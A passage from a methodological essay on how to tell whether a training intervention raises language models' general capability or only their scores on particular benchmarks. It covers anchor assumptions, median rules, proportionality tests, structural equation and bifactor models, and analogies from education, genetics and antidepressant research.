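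The extreme version treats every benchmark as an anchor. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) discusses a model of this kind, in which a treatment changes the answers to a questionnaire only by changing the unobserved trait. In the leaked-benchmark case, such a model would give an $a$ of 0.125, but it would fit badly, so the analyst could at least see that something was wrong.

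### Most benchmarks unaffected, or as few specific effects as possible

If an analyst cannot name an anchor but believes that most of the benchmarks would qualify, the median ratio is a sensible estimate of $a$. In the leaked-benchmark case, the ratios are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the median is 0, which is correct.

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a full method. They first fit the model with an arbitrary question as the anchor. They then undo the effect of that choice by shifting the solution to minimize the sum of the absolute values of the specific effects. This is equivalent to taking a weighted median of the ratios, with more weight on questions with higher loadings. They also derive confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the shift.

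If all the loadings are equal, the method works whenever more than half of the benchmarks are unaffected. If the largest loading is $\rho$ times the smallest, an unaffected share above $\rho / (1 + \rho)$ is always enough, which is two thirds when $\rho = 2$. With the loadings that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found for current benchmarks, about 55% would be enough. The method can also work with fewer unaffected benchmarks if the gains and losses on the others roughly balance.

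The rule fails when an intervention affects most of the suite. If three of the four benchmarks leaked, the median ratio would be 0.5, and the analyst would attribute the whole gain to general capability and report a loss on the only clean benchmark. With two leaks, any value of $a$ from 0 to 0.5 fits the rule equally well.

Whether "most" benchmarks are unaffected also depends on which ones the analyst collected. Adding three more tests that leaked along with benchmark 1 would make leaked tests the majority, four to three, and change the answer from 0 to 0.5. Benchmark suites often contain several mathematics or coding tests, and developers often train for those skills.

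A related approach chooses the solution with the fewest specific effects. It can work even when most benchmarks are affected, as long as the unaffected ones form the largest group with the same ratio. Suppose there are five benchmarks, g does not change, and the intervention adds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to three of them. Setting $a$ to 0 requires three specific effects, while any other value requires at least four, so the approach correctly chooses 0.

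Counting the nonzero specific effects is hard in practice because noisy estimates are never exactly zero. Analysts usually penalize the total absolute size of the specific effects when fitting the model, which pushes small ones to zero. But the solution with the smallest total size may not be the one with the fewest nonzero effects. In the example with five benchmarks, the total size is 0.9 at the true solution and 0.7 if $a$ is 0.25, so the penalty favours the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues show that as the penalty gets weaker, this method turns into their median rule, so it needs much the same conditions.

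A strong penalty adds another error by shrinking real specific effects. If it cut the estimated effect on benchmark 1 from 0.4 to 0.2 in the leaked-benchmark case, the estimate of $a$ would rise to about 0.06 to account for part of the 0.2 that was removed. Wallin and Huang also warn that ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable after a penalty has selected the unaffected questions, because the same data are used for both the selection and the estimates.

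### Specific effects that average zero

If the specific effects average zero, $a$ is the average gain divided by the average loading, which is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 in the leaked-benchmark case. An analyst who uses a factor score containing all four benchmarks gets the same answer without stating this assumption, because the estimated specific effects then have to cancel.

Some researchers adopt the assumption openly. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) defines a drug's effect on depression as its effect on the average item of a symptom scale, and each item's specific effect as its deviation from that average. This definition is coherent and suits a doctor who wants to know how much a typical symptom improves. But it makes the general effect depend on which items are included, so adding clean benchmarks to the leaked-benchmark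 case would lower $a$ even though the intervention had not changed.

The assumption that specific effects average to zero is more believable when positive and negative effects are equally likely. In *A statistical framework for GWAS of high dimensional phenotypes using summary statistics*, Huang, Hector and colleagues (2023) divide a genetic variant's effect on many metabolites (small molecules that cells produce) into a direct part and a part that runs through unobserved factors. They assume that direct effects are rare and distributed symmetrically around zero. Unlike genetic variants, which nobody designed to raise metabolite levels, training is designed to raise benchmark scores. Its specific effects are therefore probably more often positive than negative, and assuming that they average to zero will overstate the general effect.

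### No negative specific effects

If training never harms performance on a benchmark except by lowering g, every ratio is at least $a$, so the smallest ratio is an upper limit on $a$. In the leaked-benchmark case, the limit is 0, and an analyst who also rules out a fall in g can conclude that $a$ is 0. In the general case, the limit is 0.5, which allows the mediated share to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

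This assumption remains useful even when most of the benchmarks have leaked. If three of the four leak, the one clean benchmark still sets the limit at 0. However, a single real loss can push the limit below the true value. If the intervention in the general case also lowered benchmark 4 by 0.2, perhaps by teaching a long-winded style, the limit would be 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5.

Noise has a similar effect, because the smallest of several estimates tends to be one that is too low by chance. In the general case with 200 models, half of them treated, the smallest ratio would average about 0.39 instead of 0.5. A cautious analyst would therefore calculate a confidence limit that accounts for picking the minimum.

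### Does education raise general intelligence?

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied whether extra years of education improved later test scores through general cognitive ability (g) or directly. The question is the same for AI training and benchmark scores. They used data from 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in a Scottish national survey. At about age 70, the participants took ten tests of memory, reasoning and mental speed, including the same intelligence test.

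They compared three models, all of which controlled for the score at age 11. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better.

| Model | Where education has an effect | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g only | 237.40 (34) | 53,515.39 |
| B | g and two of the tests | 224.22 (32) | 53,506.21 |
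| C | Seven of the tests, not g | 206.32 (28) | 53,496.31 |

All three models fit well by the usual standards, but C had the lowest AIC. In A, an increase of one standard deviation in education was associated with an increase of 0.15 standard deviations in g. In C, the direct effects of education ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, with the largest on a test of memory for stories. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that the benefits of education consist of improvements in specific skills and are not mediated by g.

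Model C began with direct paths to all ten tests, and the researchers dropped the three that were not significant. As a check, they put the three back and found that the model still fitted better than A and B. But the version with ten direct paths has an exact twin that includes a path to g. To construct it, take any test $k$ and set

$$a = \frac{d_k}{\lambda_k}, \qquad d_j^{\text{new}} = d_j - \lambda_j a$$

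The direct effect on test $k$ is now zero. The new model still has ten paths, one to g and nine directly to tests. Both models have 25 degrees of freedom and predict the same correlations, so they fit equally well on every measure. There are nine other equivalent models, one for each remaining test, and they generally imply different effects on g.

A change in g alone would raise each test score in proportion to the test's loading. The ten-path model fits better than A, which is evidence that education did something besides change g, but this doesn't show that education had no effect on g.

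The best support for that stronger conclusion comes from the three tests to which C gives no path from education. Two involve repeating digits or letters in a new order, and one involves remembering positions in space. All three depend on g, yet they had the weakest links with education. If schooling has no specific effect on these tests, or at least does not make people worse at them, its effect on g must be small. The assumption about specific effects is reasonable, since schools rarely teach children to recite digits backwards. But it is an anchor assumption, and the researchers chose these three tests only after seeing the results.

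The majority rule leads to a different conclusion from the same data. Regressing each test on education and the score at age 11, using the published correlations, gives a positive coefficient on education for all ten tests, from about 0.03 to 0.16. Dividing these coefficients by rough estimates of the loadings gives a median of about 0.2, so an analyst who relied on the median would report that education raises g by slightly more than model A implies.

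That figure is probably too high, because education was not randomly assigned and a single childhood test measures early ability imperfectly. Children whose ability was higher than their score may have stayed in school longer and done better on all the tests at age 70, which would look like an effect of education on g. Ritchie and colleagues list the single childhood test as a limitation. They also note that g is not quite the same variable in A and C, since education accounts for some of what the tests share in C.

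A Yugoslav school experiment shows the opposite pattern, with gains on nearly every test. Stankov and Lee (2020), in *We Can Boost IQ*, reanalyzed data on 149 students who took weekly creative problem-solving classes for three years and 147 students at another school who did not. A year after the classes ended, the first group had improved more on 27 of 28 intelligence tests, by about 10 IQ points on average. An analyst using the median rule would attribute most of this to g. But on the remaining test, arithmetic, the difference was −0.27 points, so an analyst who assumed that no specific effect was negative would conclude that g had not risen at all.

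Stankov and Lee attribute the gains to broad transfer, partly because the classes practised finding many imaginative solutions while the tests mostly required one correct answer. This is the right sort of argument because it gives a reason, independent of the scores, to expect small specific effects. However, the experiment had only one school in each arm, so other differences between the schools could also have raised scores on all the tests.

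### How language-model researchers choose anchors

Language-model researchers have begun to use anchors to compare languages and model families. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests in ten languages to separate a language's overall effect on safety from its effect on particular requests. Their predictions would not change if a language were made harder overall and every request in it easier by the same amount, just as predictions do not change with a shift between $a$ and the specific effects.

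Zhang and colleagues first excluded requests that nearly every model refused or nearly every model answered. Standard methods, which start with a set of anchors and repeatedly remove the suspicious ones, then left them with no anchors. They instead ranked the requests by how much their statistical behaviour differed between English and each other language, and used the 40 with the smallest average difference as anchors. They allowed these anchors small specific effects instead of fixing the effects at zero, and added a penalty-like assumption that most other specific effects were also close to zero.

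Two older statistics that do not require a fitted model also showed smaller differences for the anchors than for other requests. One of them still flagged anchors in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for other requests. Both statistics match models on their total score, which includes the affected requests, so neither is a fully independent check.

The other check was a simulation in which the researchers knew which requests were affected. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that were in fact affected.

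| Requests affected | Effects in both directions equally | All effects in one direction | Anchors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 50% |

The method worked well even with half of the requests affected, provided the effects went in both directions. When all the effects went in one direction, it was little better than chance with 40% of requests affected and worse than chance with 50%, because the affected requests had begun to look normal. A third simulation used the mixture of effects estimated from the real data, and between 2.5% and 27% of the anchors were bad. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those estimates depended on the original anchors, so this result only tests consistency. The one-directional results are the more relevant warning for training interventions.

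In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied about 100 models on two translated benchmarks and used a simpler rule to choose anchors. They took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. After aligning the scales on these anchors, they traced much of the instability between languages to particular questions. But rankings cannot reveal a change that affects every question equally. If translation made all the questions harder by the same amount, their order would stay the same and they would all look like perfect anchors.

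The word "anchor" does not always mean an unaffected question. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), anchors are questions that some models in a reference group pass only part of the time, which makes these questions useful for setting a scale. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, use the term for questions that show little bias towards any family of models. They selected these questions using models from half of the account owners and scored the other half's models on them, so a model's own answers did not affect the choice of questions used to score it.

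Overall rankings barely changed. But on four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of model pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other switched places, far more than with random question sets of the same size. The split between owners does not reveal a bias that both halves share. Zheng and Yang fix a zero point by assuming that the family effects on each question sum to zero.

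All of these selection rules rely on the scores. An analyst studying a training intervention can often do better, because the developer knows what the training data contained. Before looking at any gains, the analyst can search that data for benchmark questions, close paraphrases and practice in the same answer format, then choose anchors from the benchmarks for which the search finds nothing. A clean search cannot rule out forgetting or subtler kinds of practice, but it provides evidence about specific effects that does not depend on the scores.

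## Testing whether gains follow the factor loadings

Benchmark scores can be used to reject the claim that a gain was entirely general, but not to measure how much of it was general. If an intervention affects the benchmarks only through g, every specific effect is zero and the gain on benchmark $j$ is $\lambda_j a$, so the gains must be proportional to the loadings. For example, if g rises by 0.5, a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 gains 0.45 and one with a loading of 0.6 gains 0.30. If the second benchmark gains more than the first, the intervention must have done something besides raising g.

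VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, prove a general version of this. Let Z be any variable that has no relation to the scores among models with the same g. Then for any two benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and any two values $z$ and $z^*$ of Z,

$$\lambda_i\,\{E(Y_j \mid Z=z) - E(Y_j \mid Z=z^*)\} = \lambda_j\,\{E(Y_i \mid Z=z) - E(Y_i \mid Z=z^*)\}$$

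where $E(Y_j \mid Z=z)$ is the average score on benchmark $j$ among models with Z equal to $z$. The proof is short. If Z matters only through g, a group's average score on benchmark $j$ is a constant plus $\lambda_j$ times the group's average g. Subtracting one group from another removes the constant and leaves $\lambda_j$ times the difference in average g. That difference is the same for every benchmark, so only the loadings can make the gaps differ.

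Z can be a randomly assigned intervention, or it can be a model's release date or developer. Confounding between Z and g cannot explain a violation, because a confounder that affects the scores only through g also produces gaps in proportion to the loadings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of old and new models seems to show a violation, because the newer models led on GSM8K but not on ARC-Challenge under its usual scoring method. A difference in g alone should have produced a lead on both.

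Researchers usually check only whether one factor explains the correlations between their measures, and then treat that factor as a cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt argue that explaining the correlations does not support this causal interpretation. In the running example, the general case and the leaked-benchmark case differ only in their gains. The correlations within each arm are identical in the two cases, and one factor explains them perfectly in both.

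### The test in the running example

All four loadings in the example are 0.8, so gains that are proportional to the loadings are simply equal. In the leaked-benchmark case they are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. An analyst who already suspects benchmark 1 can subtract each model's average on the other three from its score on benchmark 1, then compare the arms. g cancels out of this difference, leaving a variance of 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 within each arm. With $n$ models in two equal arms, the standard error is

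$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.48}{n}}$$

The analyst needs about 94 models for an 80% chance of detecting the leak (the test's power) with a 5% false alarm rate. If no benchmark is suspected in advance, the analyst must test whether all four gains are equal, which involves three independent comparisons and takes about 131 models. The table applies this broader test to four interventions.

| What the intervention did | Gains on benchmarks 1 to 4 | Acted only through g? | Models needed for 80% power |
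|---|---|---|---|
| Raised g | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Yes | (nothing to detect) |
| Leaked benchmark 1 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | No | 131 |
| Drilled the tests in benchmarks 1 and 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | No | 98 |
| Drilled an answer format that all four share | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | No | No number is enough |

The last intervention passes because specific effects in proportion to the loadings produce the same scores as a rise in g, as shown in the previous section. In a small study, many interventions will also pass that would fail in a larger one. With 40 models, the leaked-benchmark case would pass the broader test about 70% of the time.

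Because g cancels, these numbers do not depend on how much the models differ in g. The test therefore avoids the problem that made factor scores unreliable among fine-tunes of one base model, as long as the analyst can get the loadings from elsewhere.

If the loadings differ, practice on a shared format no longer changes scores exactly as a rise in g would, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose the four loadings were 0.77, 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94, which covers the range that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found for current benchmarks, and each score still had a variance of 1. Detecting a format gain of 0.4 on every benchmark would take about 3,200 models. With loadings of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it would take about 370. Benchmarks that depend only weakly on g make poor anchors, but they are valuable here because a general gain should barely change their scores.

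### Life satisfaction and mortality

With real data the loadings are unknown, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's main test estimates them from the correlations between the measures. It then finds the gaps between groups, proportional to those loadings, that best fit the group averages, and calculates how badly they fit after allowing for the uncertainty in the loadings. If the factor is the only link, the resulting statistic follows a chi-square distribution with $(d-1)(p-1)$ degrees of freedom, for $d$ measures and $p$ groups. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so four benchmarks and two arms should give a value of around 3 when the hypothesis is true.

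They applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7. The scale has a good record by the usual standards, because a single factor explains much of the variation in the answers and the article that introduced the scale has over 34,000 citations. In an earlier analysis of about 13,000 people, the most satisfied third had 0.74 times the least satisfied third's risk of dying within four years. When the statements were analyzed separately, the risk ratios for four of them were between 0.72 and 0.85. The ratio for the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," was 0.98, which is practically no association.

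Among 12,135 people with complete records, the test statistic was 57.25, compared with an expected value of 4 (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). So no single quantity called life satisfaction accounts for how all five answers relate to mortality.

This test can reject wrongly if some measures share something besides the factor, because the estimated loadings will then be inaccurate. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore developed a version that does not use loadings. It requires at least three groups and checks whether the gaps between groups on one measure are a fixed multiple of the gaps on another. They divided 10,362 people into four groups by survival and by whether each person had exercised at least once a week before the study began. The statistic was 141.73, against an expected value of 8.

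Testing the gains without estimating loadings would require at least three arms. Suppose one arm received no leaked questions, one received enough to add 0.2 to benchmark 1, and one received enough to add 0.4. The test would pass because the gains in the two leaked arms are proportional to each other. An arm that received more pretraining and improved on all four benchmarks would expose the leak, because its gains would not be proportional to those in the leaked arms.

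VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say the life-satisfaction scale may still be a useful summary of how people feel about their lives. They warn that dropping the fifth statement might make the results for the other four consistent for mortality but not for anything else. They advise continuing to examine measures one at a time until a factor has passed with many different treatments and outcomes. A developer following this advice would publish the gain on each benchmark alongside any capability index.

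### Two estimates of the same loading

Fu and Green, in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, reach the same test from another direction. They give the factor the units of the first measure, which sets that measure's loading to 1. The analyst can then estimate the loading of benchmark $j$ in two ways:

$$\frac{\text{gain on benchmark } j}{\text{gain on benchmark 1}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_k, Y_j)}{\text{Cov}(Y_k, Y_1)}$$

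where $k$ is a third benchmark. In the general case, both methods give a loading of 1 for benchmark 2. In the leaked-benchmark case, the gains give 0 / 0.4 = 0 and the covariances give 0.64 / 0.64 = 1. Such different answers mean that at least one assumption is false.

If the test rejects, the false assumption may not be the one about the intervention. The covariances give the right loading only if the benchmarks' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 both test mathematics and their errors have a covariance of 0.1. If we use benchmark 2 as the third benchmark, the estimated loading of benchmark 3 is 0.64 / 0.74 = 0.86, while a purely general gain would give 1. A large enough study would then reject the hypothesis that the intervention acted only through g, even though it was true.

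Fu and Green recommend a formal comparison between the factor model and separate regressions of each measure on the treatment. With four benchmarks and one intervention, the comparison has five degrees of freedom. Three concern whether the gains are proportional to the factor loadings, and the other two concern whether one factor explains the correlations among the benchmarks, which is unrelated to the intervention. To test only the gains, an analyst can compare the factor model with one that adds specific effects of the intervention on three of the four benchmarks.

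They illustrate the comparison with a field experiment on attitudes to immigrants, with 1,578 participants. In the full version of the treatment, canvassers went door to door and exchanged personal stories with residents without judging them. A brief version left out the stories. The researchers measured attitudes and policy views with separate sets of questions, and also had a measure of attitudes from before the visits.

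| Source of the estimate | Effect on attitudes | Effect on policy views | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 0.418 | 0.689 | 1.65 |
| Brief treatment | 0.088 | 0.143 | 1.63 |
| Earlier attitudes | 0.662 | 1.025 | 1.55 |

The ratios are so close that the factor model fits almost as well as the separate regressions (p = 0.98). However, the brief treatment's effects were smaller than their standard errors, so its ratio provides almost no information, and the full treatment's effect on attitudes had a standard error of 0.12. Two outcomes were also too few to estimate the loadings from the correlations. The data are consistent with a single underlying attitude, but they could not have ruled out moderate departures from that model.

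### What geneticists found when gains failed the test

Geneticists run this test once for every genetic variant in a study, with the variant in place of the intervention and several related traits in place of the benchmarks. Grotzinger, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic structural equation modelling provides insights into the multivariate genetic architecture*, call the test statistic Q. A high Q means that a variant's effects on the traits differ from those expected if it acted only through their common factor.

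One of their analyses covered 12 questions about neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. With a single factor, 69 variants failed the test. With two factors, only 28 of them still failed, and with three, only 20 did. Most of the original failures therefore arose because the questions measured two or three related tendencies and the model had only one factor, not because the variants affected single questions.

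A benchmark study could go wrong in the same way. If fine-tuning improves a mathematical skill that benchmarks 1 and 2 share, gains of 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 fail the test with one factor but pass once the model includes a factor for mathematics. An analyst who saw only the first result might report that both benchmarks had leaked. Drilling models on both benchmarks would produce the same gains, so the second result is not conclusive either. A ceiling can also cause a rejection. If an intervention takes models from 80% to 95% on one benchmark, the gain will be smaller than the benchmark's loading at lower scores would predict.

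The pattern of a failure can suggest its cause. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) analyzed seven cognitive tests and found 30 regions of the genome associated with the tests' common genetic factor and 24 that failed the Q test. Three regions were on both lists, which the researchers regard as probable false discoveries for general ability.

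One failure involved a variant in APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant's associations followed the loadings closely on six tests but were close to zero on the seventh, verbal and numerical reasoning. Scores on that test hardly vary with age in these data, so the variant probably affects how people's abilities change with age. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, a later analysis of the same kind, linked the activity of 76 whole genes to general ability and of another 62 to individual cognitive traits through routes other than general ability.

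Failures can also be rare. In *A genetic common factor underlying self-reported math ability and highest math class*, only one of 53 variants associated with the mathematics factor failed. But passing the test does not establish that a variant works through the factor, because the threshold for failure can be very strict. *Genomic dimensions deconstruct the clinical heterogeneity of bipolar disorder* treats every region that did not fail as acting through the common factor. Yet a region counted as failing only if its p-value was below 5 × 10⁻⁸, a threshold that prevents false alarms across a very large number of tests, so a region with a p-value of one in a million would have passed.

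Very large samples create the opposite problem, because statistical tests then reject proportionality for departures too small to matter. Geneticists had already extended the Q test from single variants to whole traits, such as years of education. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (de la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob, 2025) added a measure of the departure's size and a procedure for finding the cognitive tests responsible for it. By default, a departure counts only if its typical size exceeds both 0.10 on a correlation scale and a quarter of the trait's typical correlation with the cognitive tests. Of 20 traits, 15 were associated with the genetic factor for general ability, and five of those had departures from proportionality above both limits.

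Education was one of them. Its genetic correlations with two of the seven tests, one of verbal and numerical reasoning and one of pattern completion, were much higher than expected from the loadings. After the researchers allowed direct links to those two tests, the genetic correlation between education and general ability fell from 0.44 to 0.29. In a separate analysis of Alzheimer's disease, the same procedure doubled the association with education, from −0.08 to −0.16, so ignoring effects on specific tests can bias the estimate for general ability in either direction.

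The procedure frees the measure with the largest departure, refits the model and repeats. The corrected figures therefore depend on the assumption that the measures that stand out are the ones with specific effects, which the test cannot check. The fall to 0.29 is right only if education has no direct link to the other five tests.

### Which symptoms antidepressants improve

The same question arises in clinical trials that measure an illness with a list of symptoms. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* combines 24 trials with 5,313 patients and 17 symptoms. The drugs reduced the average symptom by 0.20 on a log-odds scale, but the effects on individual symptoms had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average. A model in which the drugs affected every symptom equally fitted the data much worse.

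Half of the variance in these effects came from a difference between two groups of symptoms. Six core symptoms, including low mood and guilt, improved by about 0.38, and the other 11 improved by 0.11. Side effects may partly explain the difference. These drugs can disturb sleep, appetite, digestion and sexual function, and the scale has items for all four. A patient could become less depressed while some of those items got worse. Similarly, a fine-tuning stage could raise g but lower one benchmark score by making answers too long.

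But unequal effects alone do not show that the drugs do more than reduce depression. The statistical model assumes that every symptom has the same loading. Long before these drugs existed, researchers selected the six core symptoms because they seemed to measure severity along a single dimension. If those symptoms have higher loadings, they should improve more even when a drug acts only on depression. An analyst would have to divide each effect by the symptom's loading before comparing the effects.

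The choice of items affects the headline result. A trial that used only the six core symptoms would make the drugs look better than one that used all 17. The same article cites a review of 15 education trials. In one of them, a single test question accounted for 40% of the total effect. This is similar to the leaked-benchmark case, and an analysis of total scores would not have revealed it.

### Correlating gains with loadings

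Before these tests existed, psychologists compared loadings and effects with a simpler technique, the method of correlated vectors, which Arthur Jensen introduced in intelligence research. The analyst lists each intelligence test's loading on g in one column and its relation to another variable in a second, then correlates the two columns. A high correlation is supposed to show that the variable is related to g itself.

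*Whole Brain Size and General Mental Ability* describes a study of 286 adolescents who took 17 cognitive tests. The correlation between head circumference and g was 0.19, which "became" 0.64 with Jensen's method. The 0.19 measures how strongly head circumference and g are related across adolescents, while the 0.64 measures how closely the tests' correlations with head circumference follow a straight line when plotted against their g loadings. Even an intervention that raised g by only a hundredth of a standard deviation would give a correlation of 1 with Jensen's method if the gains were measured precisely enough.

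A correlation is also unaffected by the intercept, which must be zero if gains are proportional to loadings. If an intervention added 0.3 to every score through format practice and 0.1 times the loading through g, the gains would correlate perfectly with the loadings, even though most of the gain would be specific. In the running example, the correlation is undefined because the four loadings are equal.

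When loadings are unequal, the correlation between gains and loadings can depend on which benchmark leaked. If the loadings are again 0.77, 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94 and g does not change, a leak that adds 0.4 to the benchmark with the highest loading gives a correlation of 0.75, which looks like good evidence of a general gain. The same leak on the benchmark with the lowest loading gives −0.79.

Statistical significance offers little protection because the sample size in this method is the number of tests. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* discusses studies of mental illness that correlated two columns of loadings to see whether they described the same factor. With 11 measures, correlations as high as 0.48 were not significant. In the paper's simulations, the loadings of two nearly identical factors were also only moderately correlated when they covered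 the narrow range typical of general factors. With four benchmarks, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and testing thousands more models would not lower that threshold.

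## Structural equation models and causal factor models

A structural equation model estimates the loadings, the error variances and the intervention's effects together. It treats the general factor as an unobserved variable and does not compute a factor score. *Structural Models with Latent Variables* (Kenny, 2011) describes such models as a mix of factor analysis, which links unobserved variables to their measures, and path analysis, which links variables to one another.

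### Fitting the factor and the effects together

The equations are the same two as in the first section, $g_i = a\,T_i + u_i$ and $Y_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + d_j T_i + e_{ij}$. If the errors are independent of g and of each other, the equations imply that among models in the same arm

$$\text{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k \text{Var}(u) \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(Y_j) = \lambda_j^2\,\text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(e_j)$$

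and that the gain on benchmark $j$ is $\lambda_j a + d_j$. Since g has no natural unit, the analyst sets Var(u) to 1. Software then searches for the values of the unknowns that bring these implied quantities as close as possible to the observed ones, usually by maximum likelihood.

With four benchmarks, the ten variances and covariances determine the loadings and error variances. The four gains still can't determine both $a$ and four specific effects, so the analyst needs an anchor or an equivalent assumption.

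Suppose the analyst uses benchmark 2 as the anchor. Every covariance in the running example is 0.64, so the fitted loadings are all 0.8. In the general case, the gain of 0.4 on benchmark 2 gives an $a$ of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The general effect on benchmark 1 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the specific effect is 0. The estimates are also correct in the leaked-benchmark case, as they were with this anchor earlier.

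With three benchmarks and one anchor, the estimate has a simple form:

$$\text{general effect on benchmark 1} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_3)}{\text{Cov}(Y_2, Y_3)} \times \text{gain on benchmark 2}$$

This is the gain on the anchor, converted to the scale of benchmark 1. It is also the instrumental-variable estimate described earlier, with benchmark 2 as the measure of g and benchmark 3 as the instrument. A structural equation model with more benchmarks combines many such comparisons, giving more weight to the more informative ones.

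### What joint fitting repairs and what it assumes

Joint fitting removes attenuation because the errors have their own parameters and do not enter the covariances between benchmarks. Among fine-tunes of one base model, where a three-benchmark factor score estimated a general effect of 0.4 as only 0.14, the structural equation model would recover 0.4 on average in a large study. But it can't make the data more informative. With 200 fine-tunes, each covariance would be 0.064 with a standard error of 0.03, and the ratio of two such covariances could vary widely.

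The model also removes the part-whole error. Benchmark 1 can help estimate g because the model keeps that benchmark's error separate from g. A leak in benchmark 1 does not affect the estimate of $a$, as long as the analyst leaves the benchmark's specific effect free.

These repairs depend on the errors being uncorrelated. As with an instrument, an error covariance of 0.1 between two mathematics benchmarks can raise the estimated general effect from 0.40 to 0.46. With only three benchmarks, the model's fit would not reveal the problem, because a one-factor model can reproduce the covariances of three positively correlated benchmarks exactly. A fourth benchmark lets the analyst estimate the error covariance as well, but the analyst has to know, or guess from the misfit, which pair of benchmarks has correlated errors.

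If many benchmarks share a narrower skill, adding error covariances one at a time becomes unwieldy, and the skill needs its own factor. The analyst then has to decide how many factors to include and how they relate to g.

### One factor or several

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six answers to this question. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models and the individual answers to over 20,000 questions from six benchmarks:

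- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit
- MATH, restricted to its hardest level
- BIG-Bench Hard
- GPQA
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories

Fitting all the questions at once would have been too slow, so they repeatedly drew a small set of questions from each benchmark and fitted all six structures to it. The table gives typical results. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, with 0.95 as the conventional target. The last column shows how well the structure predicts held-out answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

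| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | Only g | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | g affects six benchmark factors, which affect the answers | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark factors that can correlate freely, no g | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | g and an unrelated benchmark factor both affect each answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
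| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.86 | 0.77 |

A single factor fits poorly, as it did in Ilić and Gignac's data. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts held-out answers much worse than the plain bifactor, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the plain bifactor. The prediction column provides little evidence about whether g exists, since six unrelated factors predict held-out answers as well as the bifactor does. Knowing how a model did on other GPQA questions is mostly enough to predict its answer to a given GPQA question.

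They also shuffled the questions between benchmarks to check how much of the fit came from the model's flexibility alone. In this analysis, the bifactor model's CFI was 0.84 with the true benchmarks and 0.80 with the shuffled ones, compared with 0.76 for a single factor. Nearly half of its advantage over a single factor therefore remained after shuffling. Even with the best structures, some questions were more strongly related than the factors could explain. The researchers note that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has tested whether this also happens with language models.

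Unlike benchmark totals, a bifactor model lets the analyst estimate an intervention's effect on g and on each benchmark factor without naming an anchor benchmark. Instead, the analyst assumes that the intervention affects individual questions only through these factors. If some GPQA questions depend mostly on g and others mostly on the GPQA factor, the pattern of gains across questions shows which of the two changed.

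This works only if the relative weight of g and the benchmark factor differs from question to question. In the hierarchical structure it is the same for every question in a benchmark, so a rise in g cannot be distinguished from a suitable rise in all six benchmark factors. The data can therefore separate general from specific effects only to the extent that the bifactor and hierarchical structures differ. The CFI was 0.80 for the bifactor structure and 0.76 for the hierarchical one.

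Hardy and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the leaderboard. Language models with a chat template, a standard conversation format that usually indicates instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 0.29 higher on the MATH factor, but 0.22 lower on g and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. Instruction tuning could well have such narrow effects, but nobody assigned the templates at random, and the researchers warn against interpreting the differences as causal.

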